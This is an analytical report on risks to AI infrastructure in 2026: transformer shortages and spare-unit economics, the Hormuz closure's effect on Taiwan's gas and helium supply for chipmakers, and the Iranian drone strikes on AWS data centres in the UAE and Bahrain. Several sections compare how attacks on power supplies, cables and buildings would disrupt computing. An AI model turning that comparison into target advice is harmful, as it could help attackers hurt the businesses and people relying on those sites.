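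Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar manufacturers. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he may be partly right. Even with his delivery times, a damaged AI site would wait over a year for a replacement.

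Prices have risen too. Power Magazine reports a 77 per cent increase for power transformers since 2019, and the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* finds a rise of roughly 40 per cent between 2020 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation.

Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply 80 per cent of US power transformers in 2025, and that supply would still fall 30 per cent short of demand. Rystad puts non-European suppliers' share of the European market at 42 per cent. Yao and Dvorkin cite an estimate that expanding Europe's grids could take 324,000 tons of copper in 2030 alone.

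Yao and Dvorkin's model of the United States shows no shortage of grid transformers before 2030, and one in 2030 only if electricity demand grows fast, in which case supply falls 14.5 per cent short. This is compatible with Wood Mackenzie's 30 per cent shortfall, because the model estimates whether there will be enough metal. It leaves out factory space because manufacturers keep most of their production data private. It also assumes that grid transformers get scarce metal first. A buyer in 2026 can therefore face a long wait even in a country with plenty of copper.

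### How much of the queue comes from data centres

There seems to be no public figure for data centres' share of orders for large transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimates that data centres bought under 2 per cent of American electrical equipment around 2020 and could account for up to 40 per cent by 2030, but that includes other equipment such as switches and panel boards. tED magazine reports that hyperscalers' demand for pad-mounted transformers, the much smaller units that stand outside individual buildings, should grow from 1,573 in 2025 to 9,395 in 2030.

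Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortfall in grid equipment, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026), an article on Yao and Dvorkin's study. That share can't hold for every year if it counts only the data centres' own equipment. In the study's moderate-growth scenario, data-centre transformers and backup power systems make up about half of the shortfall in 2027 but only 15 per cent in 2030, when solar and wind equipment runs short. The two-thirds figure may refer to earlier years of faster growth, or include grid equipment that utilities need because of data centres.

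The rest of the demand has little to do with AI. Many American transformers are decades old and need replacing, and new power plants need transformers no matter who uses the electricity. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) also lists heat pumps and electric vehicles among the causes of demand.

### Delay without an attack, and a longer outage after one

Even without an attack, the shortage slows AI's growth, because a finished data centre cannot run until it has power. Boucher warns, in a statement carried by the American Public Power Association, that constrained supply "will slow the entire AI infrastructure buildout". Alimento says some utilities now order five years ahead. A developer who gets a transformer may still have to wait for switchgear, which took an average of 44 weeks in 2025.

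AI companies are better placed in this queue than almost anyone else. Transformers are a tiny part of a campus's cost, so a developer can easily afford to pay double for one. Dvorkin told Newsweek that utilities have to outbid data-centre developers who pay extra for speed, and that the premium ends up on household bills (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). His model reverses this priority, putting grid transformers first and data centres last, so it may overstate the shortage data centres will face.

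The same shortage would lengthen an outage after an attack, an accident or a storm. How much longer depends on the damage, because repairing a transformer can be much quicker than replacing it. The utility at Metcalf had its substation working again in 27 days. If the transformer is beyond repair, the owner might borrow a spare, buy another customer's place in the queue or take a unit meant for an unfinished building. Buying a utility's place would leave some town with a less reliable supply, and taking a unit from an unfinished building would keep existing computing running but delay capacity planned for next year.

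A weak actor owns no transformer factory or steel mill and has no say in who gets the next unit. Destroying a transformer might cause a much longer outage than burning a cable, but the attackers couldn't end the outage if their target gave in. They could offer only not to attack again, whereas the Houthis can let a repair ship through to a damaged subsea cable.

A large supplier would have more control. Yao and Dvorkin find that if the United States lost 70 per cent of the materials it gets from less predictable trading partners, the transformer shortfall in 2030 would grow from 14.5 to 25 per cent. Only one or more major exporters could impose such a cut, and China is a far more likely candidate than Iran.

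### What an idle campus costs

If a campus costs $45 billion and stays useful for five years, that is about $25 million of value a day, spread evenly. Half a million H100s would rent for a similar amount, about $21 million a day.

A campus of this size would normally have several transformers, so losing one would not necessarily shut it down. If it had seven of equal size and no spare capacity, losing one would idle a seventh of the chips.

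| Share of the campus idle | Loss per day | Loss over 60 days | Loss over 128 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $25 million | $1.5 billion | $22 billion |
| One-seventh | $3.5 million | $210 million | $3.2 billion |

The last column is a warning rather than a forecast, because nobody would leave $45 billion of equipment switched off for two and a half years when they could move the chips or bring in generators. The calculations also write off the buildings over five years, although they will last much longer, and this overstates the losses. Leaving out customers who go elsewhere and models that are released late understates them.

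Manufacturers rarely publish prices for large transformers, and those prices vary with size and design. At $20 million, which is probably too high for most units, a spare would cost about a seventy-fifth of what the whole campus loses in 60 days. With only a seventh of the chips idle, the spare would pay for itself if the chance of needing it over its lifetime was above about 10 per cent. That threshold falls below 1 per cent if the alternative is a wait of 128 weeks. A spare doesn't prevent the whole loss, since installing one can take weeks, but it still looks worth buying for a company with this much money in chips.

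A utility has less reason to buy a spare transformer than its customers do, because in an outage it mostly loses the margin on electricity it can't sell, while they bear most of the harm. *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the cost of buying and moving large transformers keeps some utilities from holding spares. An AI company that relies on a utility's substation may need to pay for a spare itself.

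### Spares, reserves and new factories

Utilities can spread the cost of spare transformers by sharing them. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for American utilities, has run a scheme since 2006 in which members keep spares and must sell them to a member in need. The obligation applies only after a terrorist attack and a presidential declaration of emergency. An unexplained fault at one data-centre campus would be unlikely to qualify, and a data-centre company that owns its transformers would normally be outside the scheme. Sharing also works badly if several members lose similar units at once.

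A national reserve could cover more cases, but the US Department of Energy advised Congress in 2017 to rely on industry's own schemes. In April 2026 President Trump declared American capacity to make grid equipment "dangerously limited" in the *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026). He authorised the energy secretary to buy equipment and finance its production, but did not specify a sum or set up a reserve. If a government began stockpiling now, it would leave fewer transformers for utilities and data centres until factories caught up with demand.

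Mobile transformers are quicker to install. In a 2012 American trial, crews moved three by lorry from St Louis to Houston and had them running in under a week. Together, the three did the work of one large transformer. Such units suit only certain voltages, though, and someone has to buy them before the emergency.

Standard designs would make every spare more useful, because one transformer could stand in for another. Tuddenham lists such designs among the researchers' proposed fixes, but Yao and Dvorkin describe today's manufacturing as only weakly standardised. Transformers last for decades, so most of those in service would remain one-offs for a long time even if every buyer adopted a standard tomorrow.

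Sensors could let existing transformers carry more power by showing when it is safe. In Yao and Dvorkin's model, using sensors to reduce the need for new transformers by a tenth cuts the 2030 shortfall from 14.5 to 5 per cent. That would help new AI sites more than damaged ones, since a transformer already running near its limit has less spare capacity to take on the load of a failed one nearby.

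Only new factories can shorten the queue for everyone. Rystad expected nearly 200 GVA of new annual capacity worldwide in 2026, with the United States in the lead. Siemens Energy plans to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia should be the country's biggest by 2028. Hitachi's new plant in Mississippi won't help with the largest machines because it will make small and medium units (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*).

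The new American plants will still need steel and copper. In Yao and Dvorkin's model, copper is the first material to run out, in 2027. American tariffs of up to 50 per cent on copper raise its price for the factories the government wants to encourage. Boucher says some manufacturers wonder whether the data-centre boom is a bubble. A transformer plant takes years to pay for itself, so a company that fears a bubble has good reason to build less capacity than its current orders justify.

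## Whether fuel and helium shortages reach chip factories

While a missing transformer delays the buildings that house AI chips, the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz threatened chip production, because Taiwan's chip factories run partly on imported gas and use helium that came mostly from Qatar. The crisis is the largest test so far of whether a weak actor can cut off chipmakers' supplies. In October, after more than seven months of disruption, TSMC reported the highest quarterly profit in its history, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). The shortages hurt Taiwan's state energy companies and other gas buyers far more than they hurt AI chipmakers.

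### The crisis from February to December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel begin air strikes on Iran, which warns ships to stay out of the strait |
| 4 March | Iran declares the strait closed |
| March | Iranian strikes damage Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar turns its gas into LNG |
| 8 April | The United States and Iran agree a ceasefire |
| 13 April | The US Navy begins a blockade of Iranian ports |
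| 17 June | The two presidents sign an interim deal to end the war and reopen the strait |
| 6–8 July | Iran hits several merchant ships, and the truce collapses |
| 14 July | The US Navy resumes its blockade |
| November | Ships still cross in much smaller numbers than before the war, and attacks on them continue |

QatarEnergy lost 17 per cent of its export capacity in the strikes and also shut down undamaged units. gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) reported on 16 June, the day before the interim deal, that the company could return all its undamaged units to full output within a month. The truce ended three weeks after the signing. By late September QatarEnergy had extended its force majeure, a legal release from promised deliveries, into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure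 as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026).

Gulf oil shipments recovered sooner than Qatar's LNG exports, which were still severely disrupted in October, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). In early November, ships were loading 13 to 15 LNG cargoes at Ras Laffan every ten days, up from about 11 in October but only around half the pre-war rate, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026).

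If damage accounts for 17 percentage points of that shortfall, the danger of sailing through the strait accounts for most of the other 33. A lasting peace might bring back about two-thirds of the missing gas within a month or two, if QatarEnergy's June estimate still holds. The rest would have to wait for repairs, which could take until 2029 or later.

### Why the ship counts disagree

Tracking companies count ships using the identity and position signals that most ships broadcast by radio. Iran can use the same signals to locate ships in the strait, so many crews switch their transponders off. From the ceasefire on 8 April to early June, transponder data showed just over 650 crossings, while American forces using aircraft, ships and satellites counted nearly 1,000, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Counts Far More Hormuz Ship Transits Than Commercial Tracking Data Shows* (2026). Before the war,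 more than 100 ships crossed every day.

The gap then widened. *Great Hormuz escape* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported that by August about 80 per cent of the traffic was sailing with transponders off, under American protection. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reported only a dozen visible commodity ships over a weekend in September, but noted that Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off.

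UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, adds American reports to the transponder data. It recorded 254 crossings in the week to 14 October, according to Schuler (2026), in *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz as UKMTO Says Most Ship Attacks*. Only 42 of them showed up by transponder. The US military reported the other 212, which UKMTO says it can't verify. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said there were about 400 in a seven-day period but didn't specify the dates. He was arguing that the United States controls the strait, so he had a reason to give a high number. Iran's army chief insisted that same week that the strait was closed.

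The latest figures for Hormuz crossings differ mainly because one of them leaves out ships that don't broadcast their position. In mid-November UKMTO's combined count was about 65 per cent below normal. Three weeks later EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) put visible crossings at 6 per cent of their pre-war level, or about eight ships a day. Some of the difference could be a real decline, since the same article cites a count of 33 strikes on commercial ships in November.

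Oil exports had recovered much further than traffic. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) puts the Gulf's October exports only 26 per cent below their pre-war level. A few large ships can carry a great deal of oil. Cooper said his forces had helped to move more than 100 million barrels of crude in a week, enough to fill about 50 supertankers. That is roughly 14 million barrels a day, close to the IEA's estimate of 15 million for the Gulf's total crude exports in October, so the claim is plausible. Some oil can also leave by pipeline, which is not an option for Qatar's LNG. The number of LNG cargoes matters much more to chipmakers than the number of ships.

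Even that number is uncertain. gCaptain reports that 11 loaded Qatari LNG tankers left the strait in the ten days to 8 November, fewer than the 13 to 15 that had loaded. The other two to four may have been waiting inside the Gulf or have left unseen.

### From Qatar's gas to Taiwan's factories

Tankers carry liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Qatar to Taiwan, where the state company CPC, the island's only LNG importer, stores it in chilled tanks. CPC warms it back into gas and pipes it to power stations, many of which belong to the state utility Taipower. The chip factories draw their power from the grid these stations supply.

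Taiwan's stored fuel would not last long if tankers stopped arriving. Before the war, its rules required stocks equal to only about 11 days of normal use. If Taiwan lost the third of its supply that comes from Qatar and every other cargo arrived on time, stocks of that size would cover the shortfall for about 33 days. In practice they would cover it for less time, because nobody would empty the tanks completely.

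Taiwan's position was much better for gas than for helium, as Simorre's breakdown of its 2025 imports shows.

| Supplier | Share of Taiwan's LNG | Share of Taiwan's helium |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 33.7% | 86% |
| Australia | 33.5% | Under 1% |
| United States | 9.9% | 4.3% |
| Papua New Guinea | 7.9% | Under 1% |
| Russia | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| China | None listed | 5.2% |

The replacement cargoes CPC bought came from countries such as the United States and Australia, and some had been bound for Japan and South Korea. Simorre says this reportedly happened in coordination with Japan and South Korea, which have their own interest in keeping Taiwan's chip factories running. By early April, about a month into the closure, the government said it had secured enough gas for April and May and had nearly finished arranging June's supply.

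Taiwan could also burn more coal. In early April the government asked one coal plant to increase its output temporarily, and it had other units in reserve, including two with a combined capacity of 2.1 GW. Nuclear power could not help in time, because Taiwan had shut down its last reactor in May 2025. Taipower applied in March 2026 to renew that plant's licence, but industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take several months to a year and a half.

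The economy ministry expected CPC to spend an extra $6.5 billion on gas and oil by June or July. In April, CPC raised the price of gas for power stations by about 42 per cent. Taipower estimated that this would cost it $315 million a month for the rest of the year. The government, which faced local elections in November, decided not to pass the increase on to electricity customers, so Taiwan's taxpayers were subsidising power for some of the most profitable factories in the world.

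TSMC could easily have paid Taipower's entire extra bill, which comes to about $945 million a quarter, or 2 per cent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue. Higher electricity prices were therefore never likely to stop advanced chip production. Only a physical shortage of power could have done that, and Taiwan avoided one by outbidding other buyers.

This may not work as well in a longer or wider crisis. European gas prices in November were more than twice their pre-war level, and gCaptain expects cold weather to make Europe and Asia compete harder for cargoes. But Taiwan uses the most electricity in summer, when air conditioners are running, and it has already got through one summer of the crisis. It also plans to raise the US share of its LNG to between 15 and 20 per cent by 2029.

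### How helium gets into chips

Some gas fields contain a little helium. When an LNG plant chills the gas, the methane liquefies at about −162°C, but helium stays a gas until about −269°C, so the plant can separate it. A country that stops making LNG therefore usually stops producing helium too. Qatar normally supplies about 30 per cent of the world's helium, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). The damage at Ras Laffan removed about 14 per cent of Qatar's helium exports, and the closure of the strait held up the rest.

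Chipmakers use helium because it carries heat away quickly and doesn't react with other materials. It cools silicon wafers while machines etch circuits into them, and it cools extreme ultraviolet lithography machines (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). Factories also use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment, because its atoms are small enough to pass through tiny cracks. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that neon could do the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much.

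Taiwan entered the war more dependent on Qatari helium than any other major buyer. Qatar supplied nearly 88 per cent of Taiwan's rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). This is slightly above Simorre's 86 per cent. The customs category covers several gases but is overwhelmingly helium. By either figure, Taiwan had one dominant supplier, whose shipments passed through a strait that Iran could close.

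Stockpiling enough helium to protect against a shortage is difficult because liquid helium slowly boils away, even in insulated containers. Keeping it for long requires special storage such as underground caverns. Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main suppliers, has such a store in Europe and planned to draw on it. SK Hynix told Reuters in March that it had "sufficient inventory", but it is unclear from that statement how many weeks the inventory would last.

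Recycling was probably more useful. After a helium shortage in 2021, TSMC expanded its equipment for capturing and reusing the gas, and Simorre cites recovery rates of up to 80 to 90 per cent. A factory that uses 100 units of helium has to buy 20 if it recovers 80, but only 10 if it recovers 90. Raising recovery from 80 to 90 per cent would therefore let it lose half its deliveries without using less helium. These are best-case rates, though, and smaller companies making older kinds of chip often have no recycling equipment.

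Helium prices rose a lot, nearly doubling in some cases by mid-March. In June Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, Nippon Sanso, announced an average increase of more than 30 per cent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve as Nippon Sanso sets over 30%* (2026). Helium is a small part of the cost of an advanced chip, so TSMC could pay these prices without much effect on its profits. The effect on a party balloon seller would be far greater. As prices rise, the buyers who can most easily do without helium stop buying it, which leaves more for chipmakers and others who need it.

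China responded to the shortage by building a helium reserve, already under way in June, and by temporarily banning exports on 10 July, two days after the truce collapsed. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks to ease quickly. Taiwan lost little helium directly, since only about 5 per cent of its supply had come from China, but the ban removed one of the few alternatives to Qatar.

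### The turn to American helium

The United States supplied only about 4 per cent of Taiwan's helium in 2025. By mid-July 2026 it was the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Helium has no practical substitute, but buyers could switch suppliers within months, which weakens the case for treating it like a large power transformer.

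By shifting to American helium, Asian chipmakers may have exchanged one concentrated supply for another, as Wang (2026) argues in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. Yu (2026) raises a similar concern in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*. Iran can't blockade American ports, but a large accident at an American plant would now do more harm in Asia, and Washington could in principle restrict exports as Beijing did. Such restrictions seem unlikely while most of the AI chips made in Taiwan go to American companies.

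American supply is also limited. The government sold its Federal Helium Reserve in 2024, and in October 2026 the Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials. Some American chipmakers were short of helium. Polar Semiconductor, which has a factory in Minnesota, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. A planned helium plant in Wyoming won't ease the shortage this winter.

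Taiwan may also return to buying more helium from Qatar once the war ends, because Qatari helium is cheap. The 2021 shortage led TSMC to recycle more, but Taiwan's dependence on Qatar still nearly doubled over the next four years. Wu Chih-yi, the head of Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, has suggested a strategic helium reserve modelled on the existing oil reserves. Taiwan would have to maintain the reserve through several years of cheap helium, which the United States failed to do with its own.

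### Whether chip output fell

Fuel and helium shortages almost certainly do not reach the factories that make TSMC's most advanced chips. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's results call in October, gives third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, up 16.2 per cent from the previous quarter and above the top of the company's forecast. TSMC expected revenue of about $53 billion in the fourth quarter, and raised its forecast for revenue growth in 2026 from slightly over 40 per cent to about 44 per cent.

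A company's revenue can rise even when it makes fewer chips, if it charges more for them, and TSMC was selling a growing share of its newest and most expensive kind. But a company whose factories were running short of power or helium would be unlikely to promise another 14 per cent rise in revenue in a single quarter. TSMC was also bringing forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 and adding another advanced factory in Taiwan.

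TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4 per cent. Focus Taiwan attributes this to the growing share of chips made with the company's new 2-nanometre process. Even if energy and helium had caused the whole fall, they would have cost TSMC about $600 million in a quarter with record profits.

The evidence on AI memory is weaker. SK Hynix said in early March that there was "almost no chance" of the shortage affecting it, but companies usually try to reassure customers at the start of a crisis. Wang's finding from the end of July is more useful. By then, five months into the war, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had all avoided broad disruption to production from the helium shortage. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting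 down a plant.

TSMC's sales also provide some indirect evidence that output of high-bandwidth memory at Samsung and SK Hynix didn't fall sharply. AI processors need this memory to work, so Nvidia and its competitors would have had little reason to keep increasing their processor orders during a severe shortage. Stocks of memory could have hidden a small fall for a while, but a large one lasting several months would probably have shown up in TSMC's orders.

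None of this rules out a smaller effect. Chips were already scarce, so TSMC might have sold even more in a year without a war. If fuel or helium shortages reduced its sales by a per cent or two, nobody outside the company could tell.

Most of the early warnings were right about the helium market but too pessimistic about advanced chips. Air Liquide correctly warned at the end of March that helium supply was tightening, and in June Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was still calling helium an overlooked bottleneck. But the crisis that TechInsights expected had not reached TSMC by the end of the third quarter. Oxford Economics was less alarmed and has been more accurate so far.

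Industry observers told Simorre they expected shortages of less profitable chips, and it is still unclear whether they were right. The disruption has now lasted about as long as they specified, but TSMC's results are weak evidence about such shortages, because the companies most at risk are smaller ones that make older chips. A shortage of consumer chips would also be hard to attribute to the Hormuz disruption alone, since demand for AI memory was already squeezing consumer electronics in May.

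### Why a smaller group could not do more

Iran did roughly as much to disrupt fuel and helium supplies as any weak actor could. While under attack itself, it damaged one of the largest LNG complexes in the world, attacked ships with missiles and drones, laid mines, and kept most traffic out of the Strait of Hormuz for nine months. This cost Taiwan, which was not fighting Iran, billions of dollars and raised energy prices around the world. Iran's drones could hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf directly, but Iran could affect a factory in Taiwan only through the market, and it had no way to direct the shortage at AI. When a traded good runs short, it goes to whoever can pay most, and few buyers can pay more than the makers of AI chips.

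The outcome still depended on circumstances that Iran might not face next time. Australia and the United States had gas to sell, Japan and South Korea cooperated, and the US Navy helped some ships through the strait. By November about half of Qatar's LNG was flowing again. A complete stop through the winter, or the failure of a second large supplier at the same time, would have been a harder test.

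An armed movement would find it very hard to do even what Iran did. The Houthis can make the Red Sea dangerous, but tankers from Qatar to Taiwan sail east and never enter it. The Houthis could also attack Gulf gas plants, as they claimed to have attacked Saudi oil plants in 2019, but Iran needed a war and a national arsenal to do lasting damage at Ras Laffan.

If nine months of Iranian attacks did not visibly reduce the output of advanced chips, a shorter and smaller interruption of the same gas and helium supplies is very unlikely to. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attack inside Taiwan on a chip factory or its power supply, because replacement cargoes from Australia can't help a factory that has lost its grid connection. It also doesn't apply to a blockade by China, which is not a weak actor, because a blockade would stop the replacement cargoes as well as the Qatari ones and leave the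 island with only what was in its tanks.

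## What the strikes on Gulf data centres changed

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 did more lasting damage to computing than any known cable cut or attack on a power grid. Two of Amazon's cloud regions were still out of service in mid-November, and the company has given up on recovering some customers' data. But the lost computing mostly served banks, delivery apps and other businesses in the Gulf. There is no public sign that the strikes delayed a frontier model or cut off chatbot users elsewhere.

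### The first two days

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions, including one in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Each region has several availability zones, which are physically separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. A customer who runs copies of a program in two zones can keep it running if a fire or power failure disables one. The UAE region has three zones.

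The first strike came at about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March. AWS (2026) said in its public event log that objects had struck a data centre, causing sparks and a fire. Firefighters then shut off the power, including the backup generators. For the next 17 hours, the multi-zone design mostly worked. AWS sent most traffic to the other two zones and said that customers running in several zones were unaffected, although some network functions failed for hours and new machines took longer to start.

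On the morning of 2 March, a second Emirati zone and one in Bahrain lost power within minutes of each other. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

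TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the strikes as simultaneous, but AWS's timestamps show that the first failure came most of a day before the others. A 100 Gbit/s connection can move about 765 terabytes in 17 hours, so a customer who started copying data abroad right after the first failure could have saved a lot of it.

### Why spreading work across zones failed

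Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone but not two, so it ran normally after the first strike and failed at high rates after the second. Existing machines in the third zone kept running, but nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. Many other services failed too because they rely on the same storage and database systems. AWS eventually listed more than 100 services as disrupted in the UAE.

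Zones protect customers well only if their failures are independent. If each of three zones is down one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two zones will be down on the same day about once in 900 years. That calculation is useless in a war, because an attacker who has a reason to hit one zone has a reason to hit the next. Zones in a region also have to be fairly close together to keep their copies of data in sync, so an attacker who can reach one can usually reach the others.

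A backup in neighbouring Bahrain was no safer. When the software company Kong tried to move its Emirati services there on 2 March, critical AWS services weren't responding there either, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

Copies on another continent would have survived, but customers have to arrange and pay for them themselves. AWS first told customers to use the other zones. After the second failure it told them to switch to another region, ideally in Europe, and by 3 March it strongly recommended moving everything out of the Middle East. Moving was harder for customers whose regulators require them to keep data in the country.

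### From hours to never

The outages affected several large Emirati banks, including First Abu Dhabi Bank and Emirates NBD, as well as the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan and the ride and delivery app Careem. AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimates of the recovery time.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS said about recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours for the first Emirati zone |
| 2 March | At least a day, then "prolonged" |
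| 30 April | Several months for both regions |
| 15 September | Some data lost for good, and no completion date |

Bahrain fared worse than the UAE, even though it had lost only one zone in March. A second zone failed there in April, taking the whole region offline. Most customers had moved out by then. On 6 May the database company MongoDB told the rest that there were no recovery options for data held only in Bahrain (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

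In September AWS confirmed that it could not restore any data or resources held only in Bahrain, or only in the first Emirati zone to be hit. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones, including one that had run normally in March but that it now counted as affected. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. According to Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, AWS's status feed in mid-November still showed a major outage in its Bahrain and Emirati regions and normal operation in every other region listed.

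### Iran's reasons and its later attacks

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. Fars, a news agency linked to the Guards, singled out the Bahraini site as a deliberate target. This is slightly odd because the drone in Bahrain landed near the site, while the two direct hits were in the UAE. Either the drone missed or Iran found a reason for the damage afterwards. Reports of these statements mention no demand.

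American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the war, but they may not have relied on the data centres that were hit. Kahn notes that nobody has said publicly whether the strikes affected any military computing. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that sensitive government work stays in facilities in the United States, although some contractors' data may have been affected. If Iran hoped to stop the Pentagon from using Claude by striking Gulf data centres, it therefore probably failed.

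In April the Guards threatened other American technology companies with operations in the region, including Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google. On 21 July, after the truce had collapsed, they said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). This time the Guards said they were responding to an American strike on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state media outlet Sputnik (2026, *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes*).

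The Bahraini region had already been offline for about three months, so even a successful strike would have interrupted almost nothing. It might have destroyed equipment from which AWS still hoped to recover data. In its public account of the Bahraini losses, AWS mentions only the damage in March and April.

### What frontier AI lost

The strikes interrupted some AI services. AWS's list for the UAE includes Bedrock, which sells access to AI models, and SageMaker, which customers use to build and run their own. The Bahraini list includes tools for converting speech to text and text to speech. Customers running these services in the Gulf lost them or had to move. It is not public how much AI work this affected or whether it involved frontier models.

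There is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model at these sites, and they would have been an odd choice for it. Amazon opened its cloud regions in Bahrain in 2019 and the Emirates in 2022, before the rush to build giant AI campuses, and its largest known AI site is in Indiana.

Inference worldwide seems to have continued as before. AWS told customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia, which it would hardly have done if those regions had also had problems. Its revenue in the quarter after the strikes was a record $42.2 billion, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Revenue is a crude measure that could hide a few weeks of slower service for some users, but a serious worldwide interruption would have been hard to miss.

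Frontier AI developers also had less to lose than banks did. A popular model has copies in many data centres, so its owner loses only the chips at the damaged site. A bank's records may exist in only one country, and losing every copy is a disaster. A local company that had trained its own small model and stored it only in Bahrain would face the same risk.

The result would be different if Iran hit one of the AI campuses planned for the Gulf. Stargate UAE, at its full 1 GW, would have about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at late-2026 levels. If global compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the world would add that much in about nine days. The companies that owned or rented the campus, however, could lose billions of dollars' worth of chips and wait months for replacements. OpenAI, the expected main tenant, still hadn't signed a lease in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS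 tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### Whether direct strikes make cables and grids secondary

If Iran can hit data centres directly, there may be less reason to worry about attacks on cables and power lines. This argument is strong when judged by how long the effects lasted.

| Disruption | Main effect on computing or power | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on AWS, from March 2026 | Two cloud regions disabled, some data lost | Still out in mid-November |
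| Red Sea cable cuts, September 2025 | Slower connections in at least ten countries | Mostly about a day, although repairs took months |
| Berlin grid attack, January 2026 | No power for about 47,600 homes and businesses | Four and a half days |
| Closure of Hormuz, from March 2026 | No visible loss of advanced chips | Not applicable |

A cut cable or a blackout leaves a data centre's chips intact, but a direct hit may make the building unusable. The owner then has to make the site safe, repair the cooling and power, and perhaps buy new chips, possibly while the war continues.

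But the argument holds only for an attacker who can reach the building. Most frontier compute is in the United States, where neither Iran nor the Houthis have hit a data centre. A small group that wanted to disrupt an American or German AI site would be much more likely to attack the local power supply, as the Volcano Group did in Berlin. That would probably achieve less than a missile strike, which such a group couldn't carry out.

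Direct strikes also make cables more important in one respect. AWS's customers saved most of their data by copying it out of the Gulf before or after the strikes, and large copies need working cables. If Iran had cut the region's cables in the same week, many more customers might have lost data permanently. Losing the data centre and the cables together would do more harm than losing them at separate times, because each is part of the backup plan for the other.

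Attacking a data centre also carries different risks from attacking a cable, because a missile strike is much harder to pass off as an accident than a dragged anchor. This hardly mattered to Iran, which was already under American and Israeli bombardment and claimed the strikes openly. When American forces bombed Iran for ten nights in July, their stated purpose was to protect shipping, and no official quoted by CNBC mentioned Amazon. Iran may therefore have faced little additional retaliation for hitting data centres. A state at peace would start a conflict with the host country and probably with the United States, so it has much more reason than Iran did to prefer a deniable attack on a cable.

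### What drones change for armed movements

Drones let an armed movement attack a distant building without an air force. The Houthis claimed a drone and missile attack on Abu Dhabi in January 2022 that killed three people, so a data centre in the UAE may be within their reach. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Kahn that data centres will attract more attacks as more military information passes through them. He also thinks drone warfare could spread local conflicts, because one side may attack the distant command posts and data centres used to control the other side's drones.

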